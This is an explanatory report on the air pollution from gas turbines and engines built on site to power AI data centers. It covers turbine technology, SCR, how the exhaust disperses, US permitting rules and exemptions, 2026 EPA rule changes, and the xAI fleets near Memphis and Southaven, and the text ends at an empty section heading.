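# Who Bears the Pollution from Gas Turbines Built in Haste for AI Data Centers

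## Why AI companies build their own gas plants and how the exhaust harms people

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Those that train and run artificial intelligence need a great deal of electricity, and the largest projects each call for a gigawatt (GW) or more, roughly the output of one big nuclear reactor. Data centers used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5 to 15.3% by 2030, according to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a satellite study of one turbine fleet near Memphis.

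Most data centers buy their power from the public grid, but since 2024 a growing number of AI companies and developers have made their own with gas-burning generators next to their computers. The industry calls this on-site generation "behind-the-meter power" because the electricity never passes through a utility's meter. It lets companies get their computers running years sooner, but exposes other people to the exhaust.

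### The wait for the grid

Connecting a data center that uses as much power as a city can take a utility years. The utility must study whether its lines and transformers can carry the load, then build whatever is missing, sometimes a whole transmission line. In August 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves a large cluster of data centers in Virginia, expected new connections above 100 megawatts (MW) to take as long as seven years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024). Developers also lengthen the queues with speculative requests, often filed with several utilities at once. By mid-2024 one Ohio utility had 35 gigawatts (GW) of requests, 68% of them from developers who did not control any land to build on, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

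Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud brings in $10 to 12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt, so a 400 MW data center that opens six months early would take in at least $2 billion extra. Turbines for the same site would cost about $700 to 800 million at the prices they quote. These are an industry analyst's figures, and revenue is not profit, but the gap is large enough to explain why developers accept generators that waste fuel and produce more expensive power than the grid does.

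Some of those generators arrive on trailers. GE Vernova advertises that its TM2500, a jet-engine turbine of about 34 MW, can be commissioned less than 30 days after the trailer is parked and less than three months after the order to proceed, but this assumes a unit is available. Pandey and colleagues found lead times of 18 to 36 months in late 2025 for newly ordered turbines derived from jet engines. Renting avoids that wait. xAI, the AI company that SpaceX absorbed in February 2026, rented its first turbines in Memphis and had a very large computing cluster running within months. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers' utility told it that a grid connection was many years away, so Vantage trucked in eight turbines and has run the site entirely on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Vantage plans to join the grid eventually.

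The International Energy Agency sees no clear evidence that on-site power is faster at scale, given the shortage of turbines. A data center's load swings sharply and the site cannot tolerate outages, so without grid backup it needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This is compatible with the Vantage case, because the rental fleet can serve the first few companies quickly and still be far too small for all the companies that have since announced the same plan.

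### How much exists and how much is only proposed

Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that catalogs energy projects worldwide, has the largest count of such plans. Its August 2026 report, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), lists 189 GW of gas-fired capacity in development to power US data centers directly, almost twice the figure six months earlier. Only 16.9 GW was under construction. The other 172 GW, about 91%, was announced or in pre-construction, and nearly a quarter of the projects had no start year. Around 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation, according to an estimate by Michael Thomas, founder of the data vendor Cleanview, reproduced by Human Progress. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would reach operation. The IEA expects even less, 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United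 States.

In June 2026, Thomas identified 59 data centers with plans for about 90 GW of their own generation, of which only about 2 GW was operating (*Bypassing the Grid*). Three-quarters of the operating capacity belonged to xAI's two sites near Memphis. By October, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled (Thomas 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*). So much of the evidence on health comes from the Memphis area because xAI had most of the early operating capacity.

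Thomas's totals and Global Energy Monitor's differ partly because they count different things. Global Energy Monitor includes plants whose main customer is a data center, even if they aren't behind its meter. But its tracker leaves out turbines smaller than 50 MW, as Martos notes. Trailer-mounted units are usually 16 to 34 MW, so Global Energy Monitor's total, though larger, could omit a fleet of several dozen.

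### The machines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft that drives a generator. In a simple-cycle turbine, the exhaust then leaves through the stack at several hundred degrees. A combined-cycle plant first sends the exhaust through a boiler and uses the steam to drive a second turbine. This raises efficiency from about 39%, GE Vernova's figure for the simple-cycle TM2500, to more than 60%, so the simple-cycle turbine burns about 50% more gas for the same electricity. But combined-cycle plants are slow to get, because large turbines have a multi-year backlog and building the plant takes about two years after delivery.

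Reciprocating engines are the other common choice. They have pistons, like car engines, and each generates 3 to 20 MW, so a gigawatt-scale site needs hundreds of them. Developers have turned to them because factories can deliver them sooner than turbines. By Martos's count, engine capacity in development for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW.

Sources disagree on the mix of generating equipment. Martos found that engines and simple-cycle turbines made up nearly half of the generating technology proposed for data centers. Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, used Cleanview's data to estimate 46% simple-cycle turbines, 34% engines, 14% fuel cells (which make electricity from gas without a flame) and practically no combined-cycle plants. Only about 30% of the capacity in Cleanview's data had identified equipment, and Hausfather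 describes the shares as a rough guide. In both estimates, data center developers rely heavily on simple-cycle turbines and engines. Utilities typically use these machines in peaker plants, which run mainly in the few hours when demand is highest, but a data center without a grid connection runs them day and night.

### How SCR cleans the exhaust

Natural gas burns far more cleanly than coal because it contains little sulfur and almost no ash. Its main regulated pollutant is nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in a hot enough flame. Operators can limit NOx by cooling the flame, for instance by injecting water, and many mobile turbines have no other NOx control.

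Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) works on the NOx that the flame has already made. An injector sprays ammonia into the exhaust, and the mixture passes through a honeycomb of ceramic coated with a catalyst. On the catalyst's surface the ammonia reacts with the nitrogen oxides and a little oxygen, leaving nitrogen gas and water vapor:

4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

The process is "selective" because the ammonia reacts with the scarce NOx in preference to the plentiful oxygen. Common catalysts work best at roughly 300 to 400 °C. The exhaust of a simple-cycle turbine is hotter, so the operator must either mix in cool air or buy a catalyst that tolerates the heat. The ammonia dose also matters, because too little leaves NOx untreated and any excess escapes up the stack as "ammonia slip", which can help form fine particles downwind.

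Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of the NOx from turbine exhaust. For the Southaven fleet that powers xAI's Colossus 2 data center, Qiang and colleagues estimated that units emit 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour without SCR and 0.04 kg with it. A 34 MW turbine running at full output for a day would therefore emit about 375 kg without SCR and 33 kg with it. The fuel wasted by a simple-cycle turbine matters much less for local air than the lack of SCR, though it matters a good deal for the climate. Mobile turbines can also use SCR, and 14 in the same fleet do. Whether an operator must install it depends on the permit, and whether it repays its cost depends on how many years of benefits the regulator counts. SCR does not reduce particles emitted directly from the stack or formaldehyde, which requires a separate oxidation catalyst.

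### Where the exhaust goes

Most of the NOx leaves the stack as nitric oxide. Ozone in the surrounding air converts much of it to nitrogen dioxide (NO2) within minutes, so NO2 peaks close to the source and thins out as the plume spreads. In the analysis by Qiang and colleagues, the satellite-measured increase in NO2 at Southaven fell halfway to the background level about 3.9 km from the turbines (95% interval 2.9 to 5.1 km). Satellites measure all the NO2 from the ground to the top of the troposphere, so this distance describes the extent of the plume better than how much people breathe in at ground level. NO2 irritates the airways and triggers asthma attacks, and studies have associated years of exposure with new cases of asthma in children.

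Farther from the plant, the nitrogen oxides react in sunlight with volatile organic compounds, which come from fuels, solvents, traffic and trees, to form ozone. This takes hours, by which time the wind may have carried the plume tens of kilometres or more. Close to the stack, ozone can fall because fresh nitric oxide consumes it. Ozone worsens asthma, as the Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* explains. The network is a campaigning group of former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its report is advocacy, but this point is settled medicine.

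Over the same hours, some of the NO2 turns into nitric acid, which combines with ammonia in the air, much of it from farms, to form tiny particles of ammonium nitrate. This particulate nitrate is part of PM2.5, the particles under 2.5 micrometres across that travel deep into the lungs and contribute to heart attacks, strokes and early death. PM2.5 travels much farther than NO2. Using a simplified air-quality model called InMAP, Qiang and colleagues found that only half of the deaths from Southaven's particulate nitrate fall within about 150 km of the turbines. The added dose at that distance is minute, and the model reaches its total by multiplying it by millions of people.

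Turbines and engines also emit some fine particles directly, which carry the same risks for the heart and lungs. These particles are most concentrated near the plant, though the smallest can drift a long way. Formaldehyde forms when gas does not burn completely, which happens most during start-up and at low output. Piston engines tend to emit more of it than turbines. It irritates the eyes and throat, and both the EPA and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classify it as a cause of cancer in people. Sunlight breaks it down within hours, so a plant's formaldehyde is mainly a concern for people nearby.

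Asthma from NO2 and any cancer risk added by formaldehyde are therefore concentrated within a few kilometres of the plant, while most of the early deaths that models attribute to NOx occur among people living much farther away. Counting only deaths misses much of the harm to people nearby. Large AI data centers are often built near cities. Of the 21 under construction in the United States, 19 lie within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide deck from the International Energy Agency (Kauf, 2026).

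### Four meanings of "bearing the burden"

To say that a community bears the burden of a gas plant can mean that:

- its people live near the source;
- they breathe more of its pollution than others do, which depends on wind and stack height as well as distance;
- they suffer more harm from the same dose, because they are very young or old, already have asthma or heart disease, or cannot easily see a doctor;
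- they receive few of the benefits, such as tax revenue, jobs or the use of the computers.

At least ten states each give up more than $100 million a year through tax breaks for data centers, according to the Environmental Protection Network, so even the host community may collect less tax revenue than residents expect.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a gas plant powers a data center near a state border, with four towns around it. One "unit" is a fixed amount of pollution in the air each resident breathes.

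| Town | Position | Units breathed | Extra illnesses per 1,000 people, per unit | Extra illnesses per 1,000 people | Tax revenue per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 1 km upwind | 1 | 1 | 1 | $400 |
| Birchwood | 3 km downwind | 4 | 1 | 4 | $400 |
| Cedar Park | 8 km downwind, mostly retired people | 2 | 3 | 6 | $400 |
| Dunmore | 40 km downwind, in the next state | 1 | 1 | 1 | $0 |

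Ashby is nearest to the plant, but Birchwood breathes the most pollution. Cedar Park breathes half as much as Birchwood yet has more illness per person, because each unit of pollution does three times the harm there. Dunmore gets nothing in return for the pollution it breathes. If Cedar Park has 2,000 residents and Dunmore has 100,000, the plant causes 12 extra illnesses in Cedar Park and 100 in Dunmore, although each person's risk in Dunmore is a sixth as high. A study that counts only people living within 5 km of the plant would include Ashby and Birchwood but miss the other two towns. If a study instead added up illnesses, most of the total would come from Dunmore.

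### Memphis and Southaven on the map

xAI's first data center of this kind, Colossus 1, stands in the southwest of Memphis, Tennessee. The turbines that power Colossus 2 stand in Southaven, Mississippi, a suburb just south of the state line, where the fleet reached about 1.8 GW of installed capacity by July 2026. The densely populated neighborhoods of southern Memphis lie immediately to the north, so a south wind carries the exhaust out of the state that authorized the turbines and into Tennessee.

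## What air permits require and how temporary turbines are exempted

Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, the owner of a stationary source such as a factory or power plant usually needs a permit for the site before building. Mobile sources such as trucks and bulldozers need no site permit, and the manufacturer instead certifies that each engine model meets federal emission limits. A power plant on a trailer has features of both, and much of the legal dispute over data center turbines is about which rules apply to it.

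### How a large gas plant gets its permit

States and some counties issue nearly all air permits, under EPA-approved programs. Their review of a new plant begins with its potential to emit, the tons of each pollutant it could release in a year if every unit ran at full output for all 8,760 hours. An operator who plans to run the plant less can use a lower emissions figure only if an enforceable limit holds the plant to it.

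Qiang and colleagues estimate that a 34 MW trailer-mounted turbine in the Southaven fleet, running constantly for a year, would emit about 150 US tons of NOx without SCR and about 13 tons with it.

The regulator then compares the total with the threshold for a major source. Where the air meets national standards, the threshold for a simple-cycle plant is 250 tons a year of any one of the main regulated pollutants. Where the air violates the ozone standard, it is 100 tons of NOx a year, falling to 50, 25 and then 10 tons as the ozone problem gets worse. Even in a clean-air area, two trailer turbines without SCR are therefore enough to make a site a major source, while an operator could run 18 with SCR and stay below the threshold.

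A major source in a clean-air area must use the "best available control technology", which the regulator decides case by case. The regulator usually lists every control that works on that kind of machine, removes those that are infeasible at the site, and chooses the most effective one that isn't ruled out by cost, energy use or other environmental effects. The permit then sets an emission limit based on that control. The limit can't be weaker than the federal standard for that type of turbine. In areas that violate the ozone standard, the plant must match the lowest emission rate that similar plants achieve, largely regardless of cost, and its owner must also obtain emission cuts from other sources to offset the new pollution.

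The operator must also use a computer model to predict pollutant concentrations at many points on the ground around the site, based on stack heights, exhaust temperatures and several years of local weather. The plant may not cause or contribute to a violation of a national standard, such as the limit of 100 parts per billion of NO2 over one hour. Where the air is still clean, the plant also may not worsen it beyond a fixed allowance. This modeling is the most important part of the review for people living near the plant, because here the regulator considers how much pollution will reach them and what they already breathe from other sources.

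Finally, the regulator publishes a draft permit with its analysis, takes comments for at least 30 days and must respond to them. The law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application, and the developer may not start building in the meantime. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to allow more construction at data center sites before a permit is issued (Harder, 2026, *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*).

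### The lighter permit for minor sources

A plant below the major-source thresholds needs at most a minor permit. Federal law requires states to run a minor-source program that protects the national air standards, but lets them decide most of its design. Many states require less modeling for these permits and do not require a federal-style search for the best controls. Some authorize categories of equipment in advance through general permits or "permits by rule", which apply standard conditions to every similar source, according to the consulting firm ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements*.

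So developers have a strong reason to keep their plants classified as minor sources. One legal way is to accept a cap on hours or emissions, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. Harder describes a Texas permit for VoltaGrid, which supplies on-site generators. The permit caps NOx at 49.97 tons a year in an area where the major-source threshold is 50. If the generators were 34 MW turbines with SCR, that cap would allow fewer than four of them to run all year.

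A cap like this can protect the public by forcing a developer to install controls that nothing else would require. It works only if someone measures the emissions and the permit covers the whole project. In July 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen gave notice that they intended to sue VoltaGrid and Vantage, alleging that companies divide or limit projects to qualify for minor permits. Neither company responded to Harder's questions.

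Dividing a project into smaller parts is not supposed to help it avoid permit requirements, because regulators must add together the emissions of adjacent units that belong to the same industrial group and are under common control. But on many data center sites one company owns the generators and another owns the computers, which leaves room to argue about whether the two are under common control.

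### The argument that a trailer-mounted turbine needs no permit

Even a minor permit takes time. Some operators and state officials have argued that temporary turbines need none at all, because they are nonroad engines, the legal category for movable machines such as construction equipment and portable generators. The argument runs:

1. The turbine sits on a trailer, so it is portable.
2. It will stay at the site for less than 12 months.
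3. A portable engine that stays for less than 12 months is a nonroad engine.
4. The Clean Air Act does not count nonroad engines as stationary sources.
5. Therefore the turbine needs no stationary-source permit.

The claim about portability is sound. The federal definition of a nonroad engine, at 40 CFR 1068.30, covers engines designed to be moved from place to place and lists wheels and trailers as signs of portability. The EPA also accepts that a turbine is a kind of internal combustion engine. There is little to dispute about how the Act treats nonroad engines, because its definition of a stationary source excludes them.

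The 12-month limit is counted by location, so the time one engine spends at a site also counts toward the limit for a replacement that does the same job. An engine also fails the test from its first day if it "will remain" for longer than 12 months. A company that faces a wait of several years for a grid connection would have trouble showing that its only source of power will leave within 12 months.

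The argument fails at the third step. The definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine subject to a federal performance standard for new stationary sources, and such standards have applied to gas turbines since 1979. Putting a turbine on wheels does not take it outside these standards. They cover only "stationary" turbines, but they use the word to mean a turbine that does not propel itself or move while it works, and they expressly allow for mounting on a vehicle.

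The EPA confirmed this reading in the preamble to its January 2026 rule, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). The agency wrote that turbines mounted on vehicles remain subject to the standards, as they were under earlier versions. A preamble explains a rule and does not bind courts, but this one agrees with decades-old regulatory text. By the EPA's account, the federal standards already covered these turbines, although Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, presented the January rule as closing a loophole in local ordinances.

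If the nonroad argument fails, the turbine is a stationary source, and its potential to emit counts toward the threshold for major-source review. A state may exempt a small source from minor permitting, but it can't exempt a major source from major-source review. A large fleet can therefore need a major-source permit even if state law exempts each turbine. The lawsuit over xAI's turbines near Memphis depends partly on this argument, according to Harder.

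Under major-source review, a plant whose emissions will last no more than about two years can skip the analysis of whether they would push the air over a national standard. The exemption applies only if the emissions do not affect specially protected areas, such as large national parks, or places that have already used up their pollution allowance. The plant must still install the best available controls. But even when a temporary fleet has a full permit, people living nearby might never see a modeled estimate of its effect on their air.

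### The federal turbine standard of January 2026

The federal performance standards set a national minimum for new turbines, whatever their location or permit. They matter most for minor sources, because a major plant's permit will often be stricter. The Act requires the EPA to base each limit on the best system of emission reduction that has been adequately demonstrated, taking cost into account. Operators may choose how to meet the limit.

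In December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration, the EPA proposed basing the limits for most regularly used turbines on SCR, with a limit of 3 ppm for large ones. It also asked whether temporary turbines should have their own category or a complete exemption, and suggested a maximum stay of 12 months. The Trump administration finished the rule in January 2026 and kept SCR as the basis for limits only for large turbines that run most of the time. The EPA fact sheet *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) gives the limits for new turbines burning natural gas. Size is measured by fuel burned, in million British thermal units (MMBtu) per hour, and "high use" means burning more than 45% of what the turbine could burn in 12 months. The megawatt figures are rough conversions.

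| Turbine | Use | NOx limit | Control behind the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, over 850 MMBtu/h (above about 90 MW) | High | 5 ppm | Combustion controls and SCR |
| Large, at least 38% efficient | Low | 25 ppm | Combustion controls |
| Large, less than 38% efficient | Low | 9 ppm | Combustion controls |
| Medium, 50 to 850 MMBtu/h (about 5 to 90 MW) | High | 15 ppm | Combustion controls |
| Medium | Low | 25 ppm | Combustion controls |
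| Small, up to 50 MMBtu/h | Any | 25 ppm | Combustion controls |
| Temporary, up to 850 MMBtu/h | Any, for up to 24 months | 25 ppm | Combustion controls |

Combustion controls include water injection and mixing the fuel with air before it burns. The EPA rejected selective catalytic reduction (SCR) for small and medium turbines mainly because of its cost.

Most trailer-mounted turbines are medium-sized. A medium turbine that powers a data center day and night may emit up to 15 ppm if it is permanent and 25 ppm if it is temporary. The EPA justified the higher limit partly by predicting that medium temporary turbines would average less than 45% of capacity, since they spend time in storage or on the road. That prediction fits turbines rented out for hurricanes and outages reasonably well, but not those powering a data center without a grid connection. The IEA estimates that such a site needs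 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses, so its turbines would average about 59 to 77% of capacity when the data center is at full load.

The EPA also had practical reasons for not requiring temporary turbines to meet a 15 ppm limit. Most trailer-mounted models carry a manufacturer's guarantee of 25 ppm, and those that reach 15 ppm are less efficient and less powerful. The agency argued that a 15 ppm limit would have raised costs and fuel use and made the machines bulkier to move. Industry commenters opposed SCR for temporary units, saying it was too complex for equipment meant to supply power quickly. These are good reasons when a storm has knocked out the grid, but they carry less weight for a fleet that a company plans months ahead and keeps for two years.

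Temporary turbines also face much lighter monitoring. The operator must keep a manufacturer's certificate of 25 ppm on site and show that any turbine more than five years old has passed a performance test in the last five years. The rule does not require annual tests. It also does not require a temporary turbine to be portable, so a unit fixed to the ground can qualify.

The EPA set conditions to stop operators from making temporary turbines permanent. The 24-month limit starts when the turbine begins operating, and moving the turbine around the site does not restart it. An operator can't replace the turbine with another temporary unit to extend the stay, though temporary turbines may replace permanent ones during maintenance. A turbine that stays past the limit loses its temporary status retroactively, so the operator may also be liable for violations during the first 24 months. In theory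 this is a strong deterrent, but the EPA or a court could enforce it only after two years of emissions.

The EPA estimated that the whole rule would cut NOx by up to 296 tons a year by 2032 and save industry up to $87 million over eight years. Two 34 MW trailer turbines without SCR would emit about 300 tons if they ran all year. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group, said the rule was weaker for some gas plants than the 2006 standards, according to Energy Central's *EPA’s New NOx power plant emissions rule*. This is true of large, efficient turbines in low use, whose limit rose from 15 to 25 ppm. But the limit for less efficient large turbines in low use fell from 15 to 9 ppm, and the 25 ppm limit for temporary turbines matches the older standard.

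In July 2026 EPA issued a correction clarifying that the temporary category is optional, so an operator can choose the ordinary limits and monitoring instead. The correction also restores rows for temporary turbines to a table in the older standard, after the agency accidentally left them out.

### The nonroad exemption that has not taken effect

Several companies and trade groups had asked the EPA to exempt temporary turbines from the standard completely, as it does portable piston engines. The agency refused, writing that an exemption could leave the turbines "subject to no emission standards at all". Portable piston engines exempted from the stationary rules are covered by the EPA's emission standards for nonroad engines, but the agency has no such standards for turbines.

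The EPA's rule excludes a turbine from the stationary standard if it meets the definition of a nonroad engine and its manufacturer has certified it to federal nonroad standards. The EPA has written no nonroad standards for turbines, so no manufacturer can certify one, and the exclusion has no effect. If the agency does write them, the stationary standard would no longer cover a certified turbine, and the clause that now keeps it out of the nonroad category would no longer apply.

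Aaron Szabo, who heads the EPA's air office, told state regulators on March 31, 2026 that the agency was considering treating large on-site generators at data centers as mobile sources, according to the lawyers Collins and Boudreau (2026) in *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet*. In September, John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, told Harder that senior EPA staff had described a hasty proposal driven by data centers. The Environmental Defense Fund's undated web page *Coming Soon* announces an EPA proposal to weaken pollution limits for data center turbines, which is probably the same one. It is unclear whether the EPA has released the proposal since September. Publishing it would not activate the exclusion, because the agency must then take comments, issue a final rule and certify turbines under that rule.

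Under the change, developers could use certified turbines without going through permit review and its requirement for the best available controls, according to the law firm Frantz Ward in *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”*. The EPA thinks the change could reduce paperwork and simplify compliance for companies that use the turbines, while manufacturers would handle certification.

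Nonroad standards apply to each machine, while permits apply to the whole site. Fifty turbines that each met a strict nonroad limit would still emit fifty times as much as one, and nobody would have to model the combined plume or assess whether the neighborhood could tolerate it. Commenters on the January rule raised this problem and suggested limits on total emissions at a site. The EPA replied that the matter needed more study, and noted that permitting authorities can consider it as long as temporary turbines remain stationary sources. States would have trouble filling the gap because the Act largely bars them from setting their own emission standards for nonroad engines, though they can restrict when and where the engines run.

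### Off-grid plants and the Acid Rain Program

On July 16, 2026, the EPA issued a memo stating that power plants with no connection to the grid are not covered by the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut power plants' sulfur dioxide and NOx emissions. By the EPA's reading, the program covers facilities that sell electricity or that must report as generating units to the Department of Energy, and "islanded" plants do neither. In a news release, the agency presented the guidance as a way to give data center developers more freedom over where and how fast they build without straining local grids (EPA, 2026). A plant that later connects to the grid may then come under the program, which could affect sites such as Vantage's in Virginia.

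Earthjustice, an environmental law group, and the NRDC asked the EPA to withdraw the memo. In their letter, Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), they argue that the agency took its definition of an electric utility from a 1990 Energy Department form that defined the term only for use in that form. The program's own regulations define a utility as any person that sells electricity. The memo's main example further weakens the EPA's position because its roughly 500 MW of turbines and engines would exclusively power a neighboring data center owned by another company, which would presumably buy the electricity.

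Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs* that the guidance exempts off-grid plants from the Acid Rain Program's sulfur trading and NOx limits. Neither requirement matters much for gas turbines, because natural gas contains little sulfur and the program's NOx limits apply to coal-fired boilers.

The greater loss is information about what plants emit. The program generally requires plants to monitor their exhaust continuously and report hourly emissions to the EPA, which publishes them online. Researchers use these records to learn what a plant actually emitted, rather than what its permit allowed. A plant outside the program has to monitor and report this way only if its permit or another rule requires it, and the records may then stay in a state agency's files. If the EPA is also right that islanded plants need not report to the Energy Department, they will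 be missing from the main federal inventory of generators too. Outsiders would then have to estimate their emissions from permits, equipment lists and satellite images.

### Public notice for minor permits

Also in July 2026, the EPA proposed to let state and local agencies decide "whether, when, and to what extent" public participation in minor permits is necessary (*Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements*, 2026). The current rule requires states to make the application and their own analysis available for inspection in the affected area, advertise prominently and accept comments for 30 days. The requirement dates from June 1973, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change.

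The EPA argues that Congress left minor-source programs mainly to the states, and that the federal notice rule goes further than the Act requires. Public Citizen argues that the Act itself gives people in every state a right to notice and comment. The Act sets out detailed public procedures for major sources and contains much less detail about minor ones, which gives the EPA's position some support, but the agency has required notice for more than fifty years.

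EPA spokesperson Carolyn Holran told the Associated Press that the proposal doesn't single out data centers and also covers laundromats and car repair shops (ABC News, *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark*, 2026). She said it would not change any emission limit. The law firm Bracewell (2026) expects it to shorten permitting significantly in states that cut back on notice. Mike Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality office, objected that people in some states would be "kept completely in the dark" while neighboring states kept their oversight. The comment period closed on August 21, and the EPA expects to finish the rule in 2027.

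Holran's comparison with laundromats understates how large a minor source can be. "Minor" refers to the tons of pollution a plant would emit on paper, and a large gas plant can qualify if it has SCR or accepts an emissions cap. Its neighbors often have the most reason to check whether the cap is realistic or whether the developer has split one project into two. Without notice, they might not hear of the plant until construction starts, when it is too late to influence the permit.

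### How states differ

Mississippi has gone furthest in exempting temporary turbines. Its regulators said in a letter about the Southaven fleet that turbines staying under 12 months need no permit. In Memphis, Tennessee, the Shelby County Health Department, which issues the city's air permits, allowed xAI's first turbines to run under a local 364-day exemption. Both exemptions depend on how long the turbines stay, not how much they pollute, so a fleet of any size could claim them. Neither can override the federal requirement for a major-source permit.

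Texas usually requires an authorization but offers quick ones. The Texas Tribune reports that data centers there increasingly use minor permits, which are more commonly associated with concrete plants and rock crushers. State law requires the best available controls even for ordinary minor permits, making them stricter than in many other states, though the state considers cost when deciding which controls are best. If the EPA drops the federal notice requirement, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality could reduce residents' opportunities to protest or challenge these permits, but it would first have to change its own rules through a separate public process.

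Turbine fleets in Texas normally have a written tonnage limit, such as VoltaGrid's 49.97 tons, that neighbors can read and courts can enforce. A fleet under Mississippi's exemption has no comparable limit to enforce until the operator applies for a permit.

Georgia expects operators to have a permit before they install generators, but VoltaGrid started work without one beside a data center in Covington, southeast of Atlanta. In July 2026 the state ordered the company to stop, S&P Global reported. Regulators acted after local activists sent them aerial photographs of the gas generators being installed.

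## The Memphis and Southaven turbines: what the public record shows

xAI used both of the local exemptions for temporary turbines, Shelby County's in Memphis from 2024 and Mississippi's in Southaven from 2025. The two fullest chronologies come from its opponents. One is the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by an environmental law group. The other is the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), with which the oldest US civil rights organization opened its lawsuit over the Southaven plant. The law center represents the NAACP, so both accounts are one-sided. But most of their dates and turbine counts rest on aerial photographs, or on emails between Mississippi's regulator and xAI's own consultants.

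### The neighborhoods before the turbines

Colossus 1 stands beside Boxtown, a neighborhood in southwest Memphis. Freed slaves settled there in the 1860s, and its name probably comes from the scrap boxcars they used to build houses. It is still mostly Black, and heavy industry has grown up around it. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* lists a DuPont chemical plant, the Allen power station and the airport among the Memphis area's largest emitters of nitrogen oxides before the turbines. In 2021 residents defeated a plan to run the Byhalia crude-oil pipeline through the neighborhood. The group formed for that fight, now called Memphis Community Against Pollution, was among the first to challenge xAI.

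Campaigners often say that the cancer risk in Boxtown is four times the national average. The figure comes from a 2013 paper in *Atmospheric Environment* by Chunrong Jia and Jeffery Foran, who sampled the air at one site in southwest Memphis between 2008 and 2010. They calculated that someone who breathed 13 carcinogens at the measured levels for a lifetime would have about a 2.3 in 10,000 risk of getting cancer from them, against a national average of about 0.5 in 10,000. The figure compares calculated risks from those chemicals, not cancer cases. It does not mean that people in Boxtown are four times as likely to get cancer overall, since about four in ten Americans get cancer at some point in their lives. The samples are more than a decade older than the turbines, so the figure describes the air before xAI's turbines added their exhaust.

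Colossus 2 is in Whitehaven, also in southwest Memphis, and its turbines are about a mile away in Southaven. About 39% of Southaven's residents are Black, as are more than half of those in neighboring Horn Lake. The NAACP counts nine schools and at least ten congregations within three miles of the turbines. The nearest homes are half a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

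The area had an ozone problem too. DeSoto County, which contains Southaven, officially meets the federal ozone standard, so the 250-ton threshold for a major source applies there. But by the NAACP's account, monitors in the county and in Memphis have recorded ozone above the standard for several years. The American Lung Association, which grades counties on their number of bad-air days, gave both DeSoto and Shelby counties an F for ozone in 2024. In 2026 DeSoto also got an F for particle pollution, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*. Memphis ranks among the worst US cities for emergency visits and deaths from asthma.

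The turbines arrived later and cannot be blamed for this illness, but it leaves people more vulnerable to the exhaust. New NOx also makes it harder for a county near the ozone limit to stay below it.

### Memphis: 35 turbines, then a permit for 15

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project on June 5, 2024, after months of private talks between xAI and local officials, and said little about how the company would power it. Residents then noticed rows of turbines at the site. On August 1 the law center asked the Shelby County Health Department for the permits, and the department replied that it had none. By August xAI had 16 turbines there, with a capacity of about 105 MW.

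In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines permanently. That April, the law center had the site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW. After Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were running, the law center had the site flown over again with a thermal camera, which can detect the exhaust heat of running turbines, and found heat coming from more than 30.

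The next day hundreds of people came to the county's hearing, and every speaker opposed the permit. The Chamber had mailed residents a flyer defending the project. The flyer listed agencies as overseeing the site, but some had no authority over it, according to Environmental Health News' *Community pushback grows over Musk-backed supercomputer in southwest Memphis*, which summarizes reporting by the Memphis newsroom MLK50.

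On June 17, 2025, the NAACP gave notice that it would sue, a step the Clean Air Act requires 60 days before most private lawsuits. *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis* (Sainz, 2025) reported the plan alongside residents' complaints about their air and health. After the notice, xAI removed all the turbines that lacked permits. The law center attributes the removal to its letter, but the county's 364-day exemption for the first turbines was also due to expire that summer, and xAI was about to get its permit.

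On July 2 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with SCR, limiting them to 87 tons of NOx a year. In the same decision it held that temporary turbines need no permit. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed both the permit and the exemption. In December the Memphis and Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board heard seven hours of arguments, and several members voiced concern about the department's actions. The board then dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything. As a result, no Tennessee authority decided whether the exemption had been lawful.

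### Southaven: a letter, a fleet and a second permit

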